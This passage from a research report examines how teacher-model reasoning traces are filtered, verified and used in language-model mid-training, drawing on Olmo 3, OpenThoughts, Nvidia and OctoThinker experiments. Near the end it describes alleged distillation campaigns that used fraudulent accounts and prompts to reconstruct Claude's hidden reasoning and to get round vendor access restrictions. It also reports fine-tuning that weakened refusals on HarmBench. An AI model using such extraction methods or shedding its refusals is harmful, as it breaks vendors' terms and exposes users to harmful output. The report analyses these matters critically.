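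Incorrect programs that pass most of their tests are common enough that Venkatkrishna and colleagues built a separate evaluation set from them. Each program in the set passes between 70 and 90 percent of its tests. With 25 tests, such a program fails between three and seven, and a test suite without those tests would accept it.

#### Linters and judges

A linter takes little compute to run, but it checks code quality rather than correctness. It doesn't check the code's output, so a function that sorts a list in the wrong direction can get a perfect score. It can also reject working code for poor style. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants tidy text to train on.

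Guha and colleagues tried using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. They gave it a question and a response and asked whether the response was a correct solution. It had no reference answer, so on a hard problem it might have been grading a solution it couldn't have produced itself.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured how well trained judges identify correct code. Each judge received two to five programs, exactly one of them fully correct, and had to pick that one without running any code. Random guessing would be right 32.1 percent of the time. One judge, trained to answer without reasoning first, was right 38.8 percent of the time, even though the incorrect programs in that set passed at most half of their tests. Long reasoning helped small judges little but was essential for those with 14 billion parameters. The researchers also cite work in which judges failed on unfamiliar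 or deliberately altered inputs, and their own evaluation includes programs edited to exploit judges' known biases.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

None of these checks was designed to detect a correct answer that follows from faulty reasoning. GPT-4o-mini had the full response when it judged mathematics, but its instructions covered only the solution's correctness. When it counted votes, it didn't have most of the reasoning. Estimating how often correct answers follow from faulty reasoning requires a separate check of the steps, because an answer filter's acceptance rate doesn't measure this.

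A bad trace is more likely to pass when there are few possible answers. A trace with no useful reasoning that ends in a guess among three equally likely labels, as in the Supreme Court task, passes a third of the time. A guess at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, almost never passes. Multiple-choice questions are closer to the Supreme Court case. Even on the AIME, though, a trace can reach the right number because two errors cancel out, or because the teacher model used a pattern without proving it.

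### Does the filter help the student?

Guha and colleagues tested whether a student learns more from correct solutions than from incorrect ones. They generated 63,200 responses with DeepSeek-R1, applied one filter at a time and trained the student on 31,600 of the responses that remained. They compared the results with training on a random half of the responses and on the full, unfiltered set. The table gives the student's average over the eight benchmarks.

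| Training data | All responses (twice the data) | Random half | Majority vote | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.9 | 41.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 41.1 (shortest responses, or English only) |
| Code | 42.2 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 40.7 | 42.3 (text classifier) |
| Science | 38.3 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 35.6 | 37.5 (longest responses) |

The standard errors are around 0.3 to 0.5, so many of these differences are too small to interpret. For mathematics and science, both filters aimed at correctness scored below the random half. Guha and colleagues concluded that no filter gave enough benefit to justify losing half the data, and left filtering out of their final pipeline.

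The results for code are more favourable to filtering. Seven of the eight filters beat the random half, and the best one matched the unfiltered set with half as much data. But keeping the shortest responses and keeping the longest both beat the random half, which suggests that the random half may have been an unlucky draw. The best filter was a classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers to programming problems from GPT-4o-mini's. It kept the responses that looked most like DeepSeek-R1's, without testing whether they were correct.

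None of the filters in these experiments compared an answer with a key or ran a program on tests. A fairly weak judge and a vote counted by a model didn't help, but a better verifier might. The Supreme Court experiment gives slight evidence that it wouldn't help much. A student trained on traces that matched the experts' labels reached 82.8 percent accuracy and one trained on majority-vote traces reached 81.9, a difference within the noise on a test set of about 1,500 opinions. Both students beat their teacher, which scored 73.9. The researchers don't report a student trained on all the traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether either filter is better than none.

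*Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* partly fills the gap, because its author had tests to run. The post reports that when a reasoning model trains on many responses to the same prompt, removing programs that fail their tests can often hurt performance. This was not true of data without reasoning, where the response goes straight to the answer. The author ran many such comparisons, but the post gives no figures for this finding, which, like the OpenThoughts results, concerns fine-tuning rather than mid-training.

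#### Why it might hurt

One of the contributor's two explanations is that variety of reasoning matters more than whether each trace reaches the correct answer. This fits the exception for data without reasoning, since a failed trace of 10,000 tokens may contain many sound steps before the error, while a wrong answer given without reasoning has none.

The other explanation is that rejection sampling removes hard problems. Suppose a teacher writes 16 traces for each of two problems, and solves the easy one 15 times and the hard one twice. Filtering reduces the hard problem's share of the traces from half to 2 of 17, or about 12 percent. A problem the teacher never solves disappears from the dataset. The traces that remain for hard problems are also worse, because a larger share of them are false accepts, as the arithmetic for unit tests showed.

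Other results from Guha and colleagues partly support this. When they selected coding questions that GPT-4o-mini had rated as difficult, the student averaged 43.0, against 39.7 for random questions. If hard questions help that much, a filter that removes them should do damage. But the same selection made almost no difference in mathematics (35.5 against 35.2) or science (33.5 against 33.8). Choosing questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave long answers worked better for those subjects, and raised the mathematics average to 41.9. Long answers may be a sign of difficulty, but not a dependable one, because the same method with GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 6.8.

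A direct test would filter the traces and then restore the original balance of problems, for instance by keeping the same number of accepted traces for each problem. If filtering still hurt, the loss of hard problems couldn't be the whole reason. Olmo 3's program-verifiable set would suit this test in mid-training because a script generates its problems and its checkers are exact.

In the meantime, practice in the OpenThoughts project has moved away from filtering. Its first large dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, contained DeepSeek-R1's traces and dropped those that failed answer matching or unit tests. The next one, OpenThoughts2-1M, combined 600,000 verified samples with 200,000 unverified ones, among others. OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million examples, had no answer filter, and the student trained on it averaged 55.3 over twelve benchmarks, ahead of the other open-data models of its size that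 the researchers tested. (Its questions and teacher were different too, so the missing filter doesn't get the credit.)

OpenThoughts-114K is one of the three parts of the General Reasoning Mix in Olmo 3's mid-training mix, so DeepSeek-R1 is among the teachers that Ettinger and colleagues don't name. OpenThoughts2 is a separate source in the mid-training mix. Unless their later filtering removed all the unverified samples, some of the traces in Olmo 3's mid-training never passed an answer check.

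### The choice of teacher

Changing the teacher had a clearer effect than most of the filters did. Guha and colleagues gave the same questions to three reasoning models and trained a student on each set of responses. The table again gives the average over eight benchmarks.

| Training data | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 44.2 | 42.3 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 44.2 | 41.6 | 30.6 |
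| Science | 39.1 | 35.9 | 21.7 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher for all three subjects, although DeepSeek-R1 averages slightly higher on twelve benchmarks (65.3 against 64.2). An appendix lists lower figures for DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher of code and mathematics, 38.0 and 40.6, which would widen QwQ's lead. So a developer can't choose a teacher by benchmark scores alone. Something about how QwQ writes seems to suit this student, but the experiments don't identify what.

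The result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is easier to explain. The student trained on its coding traces averaged 0.5 on the coding benchmarks, compared with 27 to 30 for students of the other two teachers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often omits the code marker, and its student very likely learned to do the same, so the scoring program couldn't find the student's code either. If so, the formatting error passed from teacher to student much as the special tokens did in the Olmo 3 trial. A filter that required the marker would have prevented the problem, but only if someone had known to look for it.

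Math and code benchmarks can miss large changes in how a model responds to harmful requests. Guha and colleagues also gave their student models 400 such requests from the HarmBench test. The Qwen model they started from gave a fully harmful response to 14.5 percent of them. The figure was 36.8 percent for the student trained on OpenThoughts-114K and 55.5 percent for the one trained on OpenThoughts3. The datasets differ in size, teacher and filtering, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of these. It also doesn't show that the students learned a willingness to cause harm from their teachers, since the training included no safety data, and the researchers note that earlier work had found that fine-tuning weakened refusals in the same way. But the rate more than doubled for the OpenThoughts-114K student even though every trace that failed its answer check had been removed from the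 training data.

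## What placing traces before reinforcement learning does

The OpenThoughts student models trained on traces during supervised fine-tuning. Developers who move traces to an earlier stage expect the finished model to gain more from them. Testing this takes a lot of compute, because a proper comparison requires pretraining the same model several times. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this at Nvidia with 8-billion-parameter models in *Front-Loading Reasoning*.

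### Nvidia's experiment with early reasoning data

Akter and colleagues trained four models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20 percent of the tokens. One used a diverse Nvidia collection of 336 billion tokens, whose answers average only about 550 tokens. Another used 1.2 million long traces from the OpenThoughts project, which average more than 10,000 tokens, and the last used both datasets. The team then applied SFT on the long traces to all four models, and also applied reinforcement learning to the baseline and the model trained on both datasets.

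| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 | 37.92 |
| Long traces | 54.98 | 37.33 | Not reported |
| Diverse data | 64.09 | 46.70 | Not reported |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 | 56.66 |

The benchmarks differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Most of the early gain is in mathematics, where the diverse data raised the average from 47.17 to 75.56. Commonsense and reading tasks barely changed (75.63 against 76.48). After reinforcement learning, the model trained on both datasets scored 45.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, and the baseline scored 12.3 percent.

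Akter and colleagues conclude that the advantage widens at every stage of post-training, but their detailed results don't support this for reinforcement learning. On the eight benchmarks they used both before and after reinforcement learning, the baseline's average rose from 36.1 to 37.9, while the other model's fell from 56.9 to 56.7. The gap therefore shrank from 20.8 points to 18.7, though it remained large.

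Some of the gap may exist because a model that has seen worked solutions throughout pretraining is better at finishing one in the expected format, not because it reasons better. After SFT, the baseline scored 15.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, and the model pretrained on long traces scored 8.5. Random guessing would give 25. Scores that low suggest that many responses ended without an answer the scoring program could read. The baseline's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, also fell from 61.7 after pretraining to 52.1 after SFT and 41.1 after reinforcement learning.

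#### Could the baseline catch up?

To test whether more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could replace reasoning data in pretraining, Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's SFT. Its average score rose to 34.01, still below the 37.33 of the weakest of the three models pretrained with reasoning data. They report a gain of 7.39 points over a baseline score of 26.62, which appears to be an average over several SFT datasets. Compared with the baseline trained on the same long traces, the gain is 4.1 points, which is more than half of the gap to the weakest of the three models and about a fifth of the gap to the strongest.

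The models in this comparison were not trained on equal amounts of reasoning data, although the question in the paper's abstract is whether early reasoning data is better "when the token counts are controlled". SFT used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens if each has 10,000. This was the baseline's only reasoning data. The other three models had the same amount in SFT and another 200 billion tokens in pretraining, or about five times as much in total. Doubling the baseline's SFT still left it with less than half as much as the others, and may have added little new text, since 4.8 million examples already means about four passes over the long traces.

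The results show that adding a large amount of reasoning data to pretraining helps, and that a modest increase in SFT doesn't make up for leaving it out. They don't show that the same tokens would help less if added later. Testing that would require giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, but at different points in training.

The experiment also tested pretraining rather than mid-training. The reasoning data was in the mix from the start, and no model received it only in a late stage with a falling learning rate, the way Olmo 3 did. The best-performing model might have done equally well with all its reasoning data in the last fifth of training, or with much less reasoning data.

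The comparison between diverse data and long traces has a similar problem. The long traces contain roughly 12 billion tokens, so filling a 200-billion-token share takes about 17 passes over them. The diverse collection was large enough to fill its share without repetition. Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining benefits more from diversity and scale than from quality, but repetition could also explain the weak result for long traces.

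### What a microanneal can measure

Ettinger and colleagues tested mid-training data more directly, and with much less compute, using the microanneals mentioned earlier. In the standard version, they continued training a pretrained checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web pages, and compared it with the same checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. The difference in scores estimates what the dataset adds beyond more training. They used smaller runs for datasets with fewer than 5 billion tokens.

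The next table shows a 5-billion-token microanneal on the meta-reasoning and program-verifiable sets. Minerva is another mathematics benchmark.

| Benchmark | Web pages only | With reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| HumanEval | 7.9 | 19.5 |
| MBPP | 6.2 | 12.6 |
| MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| Generative question answering | 53.7 | 52.9 |

The reasoning data roughly doubled the scores on three of the four mathematics and coding benchmarks and slightly lowered scores on general questions. Some of this gain is expected, because web pages contain little that resembles the test problems. In other microanneals, the team compared the meta-reasoning data with a mix of other mathematics and code, which should be a stronger baseline, but the reported gains were even larger, at about 14 points on Minerva and HumanEval and 20 on MBPP. The size of the benefit evidently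 depends on details of the setup, so these figures are more useful for ranking datasets than for predicting how a finished model will perform.

For a test closer to the real recipe, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training for the full 100 billion tokens with and without traces and instruction data, keeping the total constant. Including them raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7. Mathematics gained the most, from 43.1 to 48.7, while code rose only from 23.3 to 24.4. Scores on general questions also improved, unlike in the microanneal.

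This result can't be attributed to the traces alone, because the team added and removed them together with the instruction data. Some of the improvement on general questions may also come from leaked benchmark questions, if the mix used in the comparison contained Flan, where the team found many of them. That mix was the third of the team's five main candidates, and the team introduced its decontamination process only with the fifth.

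Random variation matters for differences this small. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the weights. The merged model beat one run by 2.9 points in mathematics and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. A drop of 1.5 on MMLU in a single microanneal could therefore be partly noise, but the gain on HumanEval is too large to be explained that way.

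All of these figures describe base models. When Ettinger and colleagues put candidate mixes through SFT, the first and third mixes scored almost the same (35.2 and 35.3), although the third had scored a full point higher as a base model. The fifth mix reached 37.3. *OctoThinker* reports the opposite mismatch, in which longer mid-training often improved the results of reinforcement learning without changing the base model's scores much. Base-model benchmarks alone can therefore overstate or understate the value of traces.

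### Why reinforcement learning depends on earlier data

Reinforcement learning can't reward a reasoning habit that never appears in the model's attempts, just as the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Suppose a model checks its answer by substituting it back into the problem in 1 percent of its attempts. If each problem gets a group of 16 attempts, as in the earlier Olmo 3 example, about 15 percent of groups contain at least one check. If the habit appears in 10 percent of attempts, 81 percent of groups contain one. If it appears in one attempt in 10,000, only about one group in 600 does, so training can rarely reward it.

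Rare behaviour also changes more slowly when the model does produce it. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, derive how much a single update changes the probability p of a sampled token:

Δp ≈ ηA · p · [(1 − p)² + Σⱼ qⱼ²]

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage (the reward minus the group's average, in the method described earlier), and the qⱼ are the probabilities of the other tokens. Suppose the next token can either begin a check or move on. If each option has a probability of one half, sampling the check in a successful attempt raises its probability by 0.25ηA. If the check starts at 1 percent, the increase is about 0.02ηA, and the model samples it only a fiftieth as often. Together, these two effects make the probability of checking grow more than 600 times faster from one half than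 from 1 percent.

This calculation treats the choice at one position as independent of all others. In a real model, the same weights affect every position, so a habit learned in one place can spread to another. The calculation still explains why a little imitation before reinforcement learning can make a big difference. If mid-training raises a habit's frequency from one attempt in 10,000 to one in ten, reinforcement learning can raise it further.

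#### Qwen and Llama

*OctoThinker* applied the same reinforcement learning to two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen model improved across the benchmarks, and its correct responses gradually grew longer. The Llama model improved little, and on GSM8K it got worse. It usually began with a boxed answer, then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Neither developer has disclosed its pretraining data in detail, so the comparison alone can't explain the difference.

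The researchers therefore gave the Llama model 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different mixes, following each with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The choice of web pages alone made a large difference. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical pages, improved the later results substantially. With FineMath-4plus, another such collection, there was little gain and the model still fell into repetition.

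The researchers then replaced a tenth of the web pages with worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, models trained on short solutions did no better than those trained on web pages alone, while models trained on long traces did significantly better. The long traces also made reinforcement learning unstable: performance suddenly dropped and response length rose sharply. Adding 1 percent instruction data made the short solutions useful, but the long-trace model still eventually deteriorated. To stabilise training, the researchers changed the prompt and gradually raised the maximum response length.

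With 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the first 200 billion tokens, before the researchers split training into separate branches for short solutions, long traces and a combination of the two. Traces therefore can't account for all of the improvement.

#### Teaching particular habits

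Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tried to teach useful reasoning habits directly. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they added synthetic traces that demonstrate particular habits and reported better results after reinforcement learning. Akter and colleagues note that this work used small datasets and narrow tasks. Gandhi and colleagues' work helped inspire Olmo 3's meta-reasoning data.

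Experts disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to what a model already does. RRV and colleagues cite work arguing that it mainly amplifies behaviour already present in the base model, and other work finding real gains under specific conditions. In their own tests of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of a single attempt from 11.1 to 16.9 percent, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 46.3 to 44.2 percent. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but lost some that it had previously solved through luck or the variety of its attempts.

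### The student's own traces against QwQ's

RRV and colleagues wanted to avoid this narrowing without relying on a stronger teacher. They had the model solve the GSM8K training questions in up to 64 ways, each based on advice from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or solving a simpler problem first. For each question and approach, they drew 128 solutions, kept those with the correct final answer, and used a reward model to select the one that best followed the approach. They then trained the model on the selected solutions before reinforcement learning.

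They call this stage mid-training, but by this report's definition it is fine-tuning. It lasted 444 steps and started from an instruction-tuned model. The results are some evidence about what kind of data prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a stage of 100 billion tokens.

The table shows average scores after reinforcement learning.

| Solutions per question before RL | One attempt | At least one success in 64 |
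|---|---|---|
| None | 16.87 | 44.22 |
| 2 | 17.11 | 43.04 |
| 4 | 17.18 | 43.97 |
| 8 | 16.75 | 44.09 |
| 16 | 18.35 | 48.09 |
| 32 | 17.32 | 45.21 |
| 64 | 17.91 | 47.62 |

The benefit is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With eight or fewer solutions per question, the model did no better over 64 attempts than with reinforcement learning alone. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 solutions worked best because reinforcement learning also drew 16 attempts per problem, which gave each approach a chance to appear. They may be right, since a second model that drew eight attempts per problem did best with eight solutions on three of four benchmarks. But the drop at 32 solutions and the recovery at 64 could also reflect variation between training runs.

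All runs had the same number of steps, so those with more solutions per question also used larger batches and more text. A separate experiment controlled for this by training the model on either 7,408 questions with one solution each or 463 questions with 16 solutions each, which gives the same total number of solutions. Results were about 7 percent better in relative terms with the smaller set of questions.

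#### Solutions with wrong answers

Another experiment kept the different approaches but used only solutions with wrong final answers. After reinforcement learning, the models prepared on these solutions did worse on all six benchmarks than the model with no preparation, and adding more approaches didn't help. This counts against the idea that only the structure of a trace matters to a weak student.

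It doesn't show that developers need to remove every wrong answer, though. A dataset with only wrong answers is very different from an unfiltered one with mostly right answers from a good teacher. The OpenThoughts experiments compared more realistic datasets and found little benefit from filtering, but they ended with SFT. Someone would have to run reinforcement learning on models trained on filtered and unfiltered data to find out whether errors that seem harmless after SFT cause problems later.

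#### A stronger teacher with longer answers

RRV and colleagues also compared their data with traces from QwQ-32B, drawing 16 per question. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains, here using numerical representations of the text. Out of a maximum of 16, the student's own solutions scored 13.81 and QwQ's scored 10.95. After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned from its own solutions did better over 64 attempts than the one that had learned from QwQ's, and about as well or better on a single attempt.

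The comparison involves more than the choice of teacher. The student had instructions to use 16 different approaches, and the paper doesn't describe giving QwQ the same instructions. QwQ could well have produced more variety if asked. The QwQ-trained model may also have been at a disadvantage because reinforcement learning cut off responses at 3,072 tokens and QwQ tends to write at length. RRV and colleagues found that the QwQ-trained model's attempts were notably more verbose and repetitive than the self-trained model's, so many may have been cut off before giving an answer.

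Self-generated data appeals to developers who worry about inheriting habits from another company's model, because it involves no outside teacher. It can still strengthen the student's existing habits, including bad ones. In this case, a second model also influenced the data, because the reward model chose which correct solution to keep. If the reward model gave higher scores to a certain tone or way of arguing, the selected solutions would reflect that.

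### What survives later training

A habit acquired in mid-training reaches users only if it survives SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove a useless habit. If a habit is equally common in right and wrong attempts, the cancellation described earlier stops reinforcement learning from creating it, but also from steadily discouraging it if it already exists. Some developers penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, which makes existing habits harder to change. Akter and colleagues used a small penalty, while RRV and colleagues and the *OctoThinker* team used none.

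SFT can more strongly counter a habit the model learned earlier, but only if the SFT examples lack that habit. Olmo 3 trains on QwQ traces in both mid-training and SFT, so SFT further trains the model to imitate any tendency common in those traces.

Verbosity is the clearest example of a habit from traces that lasts into reinforcement learning. The Llama model in *OctoThinker* learned from long traces, and its responses then grew much longer during reinforcement learning. The model trained on QwQ's traces was also still verbose and repetitive during reinforcement learning. But verbosity is closely connected to the task, since longer reasoning often helps a model reach the right answer. Traits less connected to the task, such as a political opinion or a preference for a certain product, might not last in the same way.

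RRV and colleagues found that a model combined problem-solving approaches more often after reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify which of Pólya's approaches appeared in one solution to each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. After imitation on 16 approaches per question, 23.3 percent of solutions (7 of 30) combined more than one approach. After reinforcement learning, 56.7 percent (17 of 30) did, even though the training solutions had not explicitly demonstrated such combinations. The increase is probably real, but the sample is too small to say how large it is. The result suggests that the finished model's habits can include combinations that nobody would have found by searching the training data.

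Early data can also have effects that only appear after later training. In the Nvidia experiment, adding long traces to the diverse pretraining data barely changed the base model's average (64.07 against 64.09). After both models went through the same SFT, the one pretrained with the long traces was 4.25 points ahead. If the team sampled the two datasets in proportion to their size, the long traces made up less than 1 percent of pretraining. SFT used the same long traces, so the second exposure probably built on the first. An unwanted habit could develop the same way if its source appears in both stages, and a test of the base model might not reveal it.

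Later training can also hide or undo early effects. Akter and colleagues took the models pretrained with reasoning data and fine-tuned them on the diverse collection instead of the long traces. These models averaged 32.3 in mathematics, compared with 42.8 for the baseline fine-tuned on long traces, so a poor choice of SFT data wiped out the advantage of 200 billion tokens of early reasoning data. But the same models did better on instruction following after fine-tuning on the diverse collection (54.6) than on the long traces (43.6). Whether an early effect appears to have survived therefore depends on which behaviour researchers test.

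#### Safety training

Safety training usually comes late, after the model has learned most of its behaviour. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training "cannot guarantee to fix" toxic, biased or false output learned in pretraining. It proposes using a finished model to intervene during pretraining. The text is split into chunks of 128 tokens, and the finished model rewrites the next chunk if it is unsafe or of poor quality. The finished model also judges continuations written by the model being trained, and training favours the better ones.

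In experiments that continued the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the reported relative improvements over standard pretraining were 18.5 percent in safety and 36.2 percent in factuality. This shows that earlier intervention can improve a pretrained model, but not how much of the difference would persist after both models had gone through the same safety training.

The method also gives the finished model a lot of influence over what the new one learns. When Tan and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite unsafe passages, it refused, so they had to fine-tune it for the task. Its own safety training had interfered with producing data meant to make another model safer. The researchers noticed this because refusals are easy to see, but a subtler preference about how to rewrite a passage could enter the data unnoticed.

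None of these experiments tracks an unwanted trait, unrelated to the task, from mid-training to a finished model. Olmo 3 would suit such a study because its checkpoints are public. Researchers could choose a habit that is common in the traces but irrelevant to getting the right answer, and count how often it appears after each of mid-training, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They would also need a version of the model mid-trained without the traces, to separate the effect of traces in mid-training from the effect of traces in SFT.

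## Who chooses the teacher and the verifier

The experiments above take the teacher and the verifier as given. Choosing them involves at least nine separate decisions, which different people may make at different times.

| Decision | Record it usually leaves | Who could notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher family | Dataset description, licence notice | Anyone who reads the description |
| Exact checkpoint | Version name in a job log | Colleagues with the log; outsiders only if the weights are public |
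| System prompt and sampling settings | Generation script | Whoever reviews the script |
| Problem set | The problems themselves | Anyone with the data |
| Answer key or tests | A separate file, sometimes unpublished | Someone who solves the problems again |
| Acceptance rule | Filtering script, rejected traces if kept | Someone who has the rejected traces |
| Rewriting model | A second prompt, the original text if kept | Someone who compares the two versions |
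| Share of the mix | Training configuration | The training team; outsiders if it publishes the mix |
| Final acceptance | Benchmark scores | The evaluation team |

The system prompt is the standing instruction a teacher receives before each problem. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Neither appears in the finished trace, so someone who reads the dataset sees only their effects. The dataset contains the problems and the accepted traces, but most of the other decisions are recorded only in scripts and logs, which may not be kept.

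Even a developer that documents its data carefully can leave it unclear which checkpoint generated that data. Nvidia's model card for Nemotron 3 Nano, *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), lists the generating model for each synthetic dataset, often down to a dated release such as DeepSeek-R1-0528. But the entry for 1.2 billion tokens of scientific coding data lists Qwen3-235B-A22B and links to a later release, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. Another entry lists the same name and links to the original. This is probably a documentation error, but a reader can't tell which model generated the coding data.

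The card has no column for the verifier. Nvidia says it used compilers, numerical checks and language identification across its post-training data, but doesn't match them to datasets or give thresholds. Someone investigating an odd habit in the model could therefore find the likely teacher fairly quickly, but would have much more trouble finding out which check the teacher's traces had passed.

### How a dataset got into Olmo 3

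Ettinger and colleagues describe a process in which contributors working on particular skills, such as mathematics or code, find or generate candidate datasets and test each one in a microanneal. Promising candidates go into the next version of the full 100-billion-token mix, which the team tests as a whole. In each of the five main rounds of full-mix tests, the team scored the resulting model on its 43-task benchmark suite for base models, then put the model through SFT and scored it again.

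The people who propose a dataset usually choose the teacher, the prompt, the problems and the acceptance rule before anyone else gets involved. The central tests measure how the dataset affects a model's scores, and nobody has to read the traces to run them.

The scores the team reports for these tests all measure capability in general knowledge, question answering, mathematics and code. The result after SFT is a single average, so if a safety benchmark contributed to it, higher mathematics scores could mask a drop in safety. The headline results for the finished model cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. The chat benchmark comes closest to measuring a trait, because a judge model compares whole responses and style affects its verdict. The safety check and the filter for a model's references to itself, described earlier, apply to the text before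 training, so they can't show what the student has learned from it.

The microanneals exposed one unintended habit, emitting special chat tokens, but only because it sharply lowered the scores. Any habit that didn't affect the scores would have gone unnoticed.

Licence terms also determined which models wrote the data. Because of the naming condition that ruled out SwallowMath, the Allen Institute (Ai2) replaced three Llama-written datasets, two of mathematics and one of Python code, with versions by Qwen models. The replacements hold about 17.4 billion tokens, more than a sixth of the mid-training mix. In trials, the new mathematics data did about as well as the old, but the new code data did worse when the amounts of text were equal. It raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the Llama version, though a larger amount of the new data raised it by 13.5. Ai2 used the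 new code data anyway because of the licence condition, so the change of teacher didn't require a view about the character of Llama or Qwen.

Developers also choose what to take from larger pools of data, a decision that is easily overlooked. Ai2 used 8.3 billion of the roughly 37.6 billion tokens in its nine sets of traces, and 1.25 billion of the 20.9 billion in the Llama Nemotron collection. It also published the pools, so outsiders can compare the selected data with the rest, which few other developers allow.

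Ai2 lists its contributors by role, and many of the people it credits with evaluation methods also appear on its list for curating and testing mid-training and post-training data. This overlap is normal for a research team, where the person who knows how to generate good code data often knows how to test for it. But it means the evaluation wasn't an independent check on the data in the way an outside audit would be.

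### Teachers from outside

An external teacher can be a model that the developer downloads or a service that it pays for. Anyone can download QwQ-32B and run the same weights again next year. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which generated three of Olmo 3's trace datasets, are services that OpenAI can change or withdraw. Ai2 publishes its prompts, but an outsider who sends them to OpenAI again cannot prove that the same model is answering.

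Vendors can also withhold the reasoning. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, notes that the strongest commercial models now return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning. Wang, who is promoting a data service based on this method, has another model write a plausible trace that leads to the answer. The resulting trace draws on two models but doesn't record how either reached the answer. The Olmo 3 traces from GPT-4.1 are similar. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so its "thinking" is text it was prompted to write.

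A vendor may even change its output because it suspects that someone is training on it. Anthropic announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it was developing safeguards, some in the model itself, to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation without affecting ordinary customers, but it gave no details. If these safeguards alter the text, a developer training on Claude's output could be using traces that Anthropic has deliberately made worse, and checking the final answers might not reveal it.

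Many vendors' terms forbid the practice. OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The wording leaves room for dispute about what counts as competing, for example whether the clause applies to a non-profit institute that gives its models away.

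### The disputes over distillation in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs in violation of its terms. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

For comparison, Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains about 3.3 million documents of reasoning traces. An exchange isn't the same as a training document, but the MiniMax figure is clearly large enough to supply a whole stage of training, while the DeepSeek figure is rather small for that. A small number of exchanges could still matter if the developer used them for something other than bulk text. Anthropic alleges that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a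 reward model for reinforcement learning. Claude would then have been a verifier as well as a teacher.

In the same statement, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic believes these were meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such topics. If so, the people writing the prompts used Claude to produce a trait that Anthropic had never intended to teach. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A dataset collected in those weeks would come from two different checkpoints, even if its label named only Claude.

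The companies allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's raw reasoning because they could not access it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried something similar.

Other American developers made similar claims that month. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had documented extraction attempts against Gemini. In June, Anthropic extended its accusations to Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the teachers for many of the student models in this report. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who says distillation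 is widely used and calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's questions.

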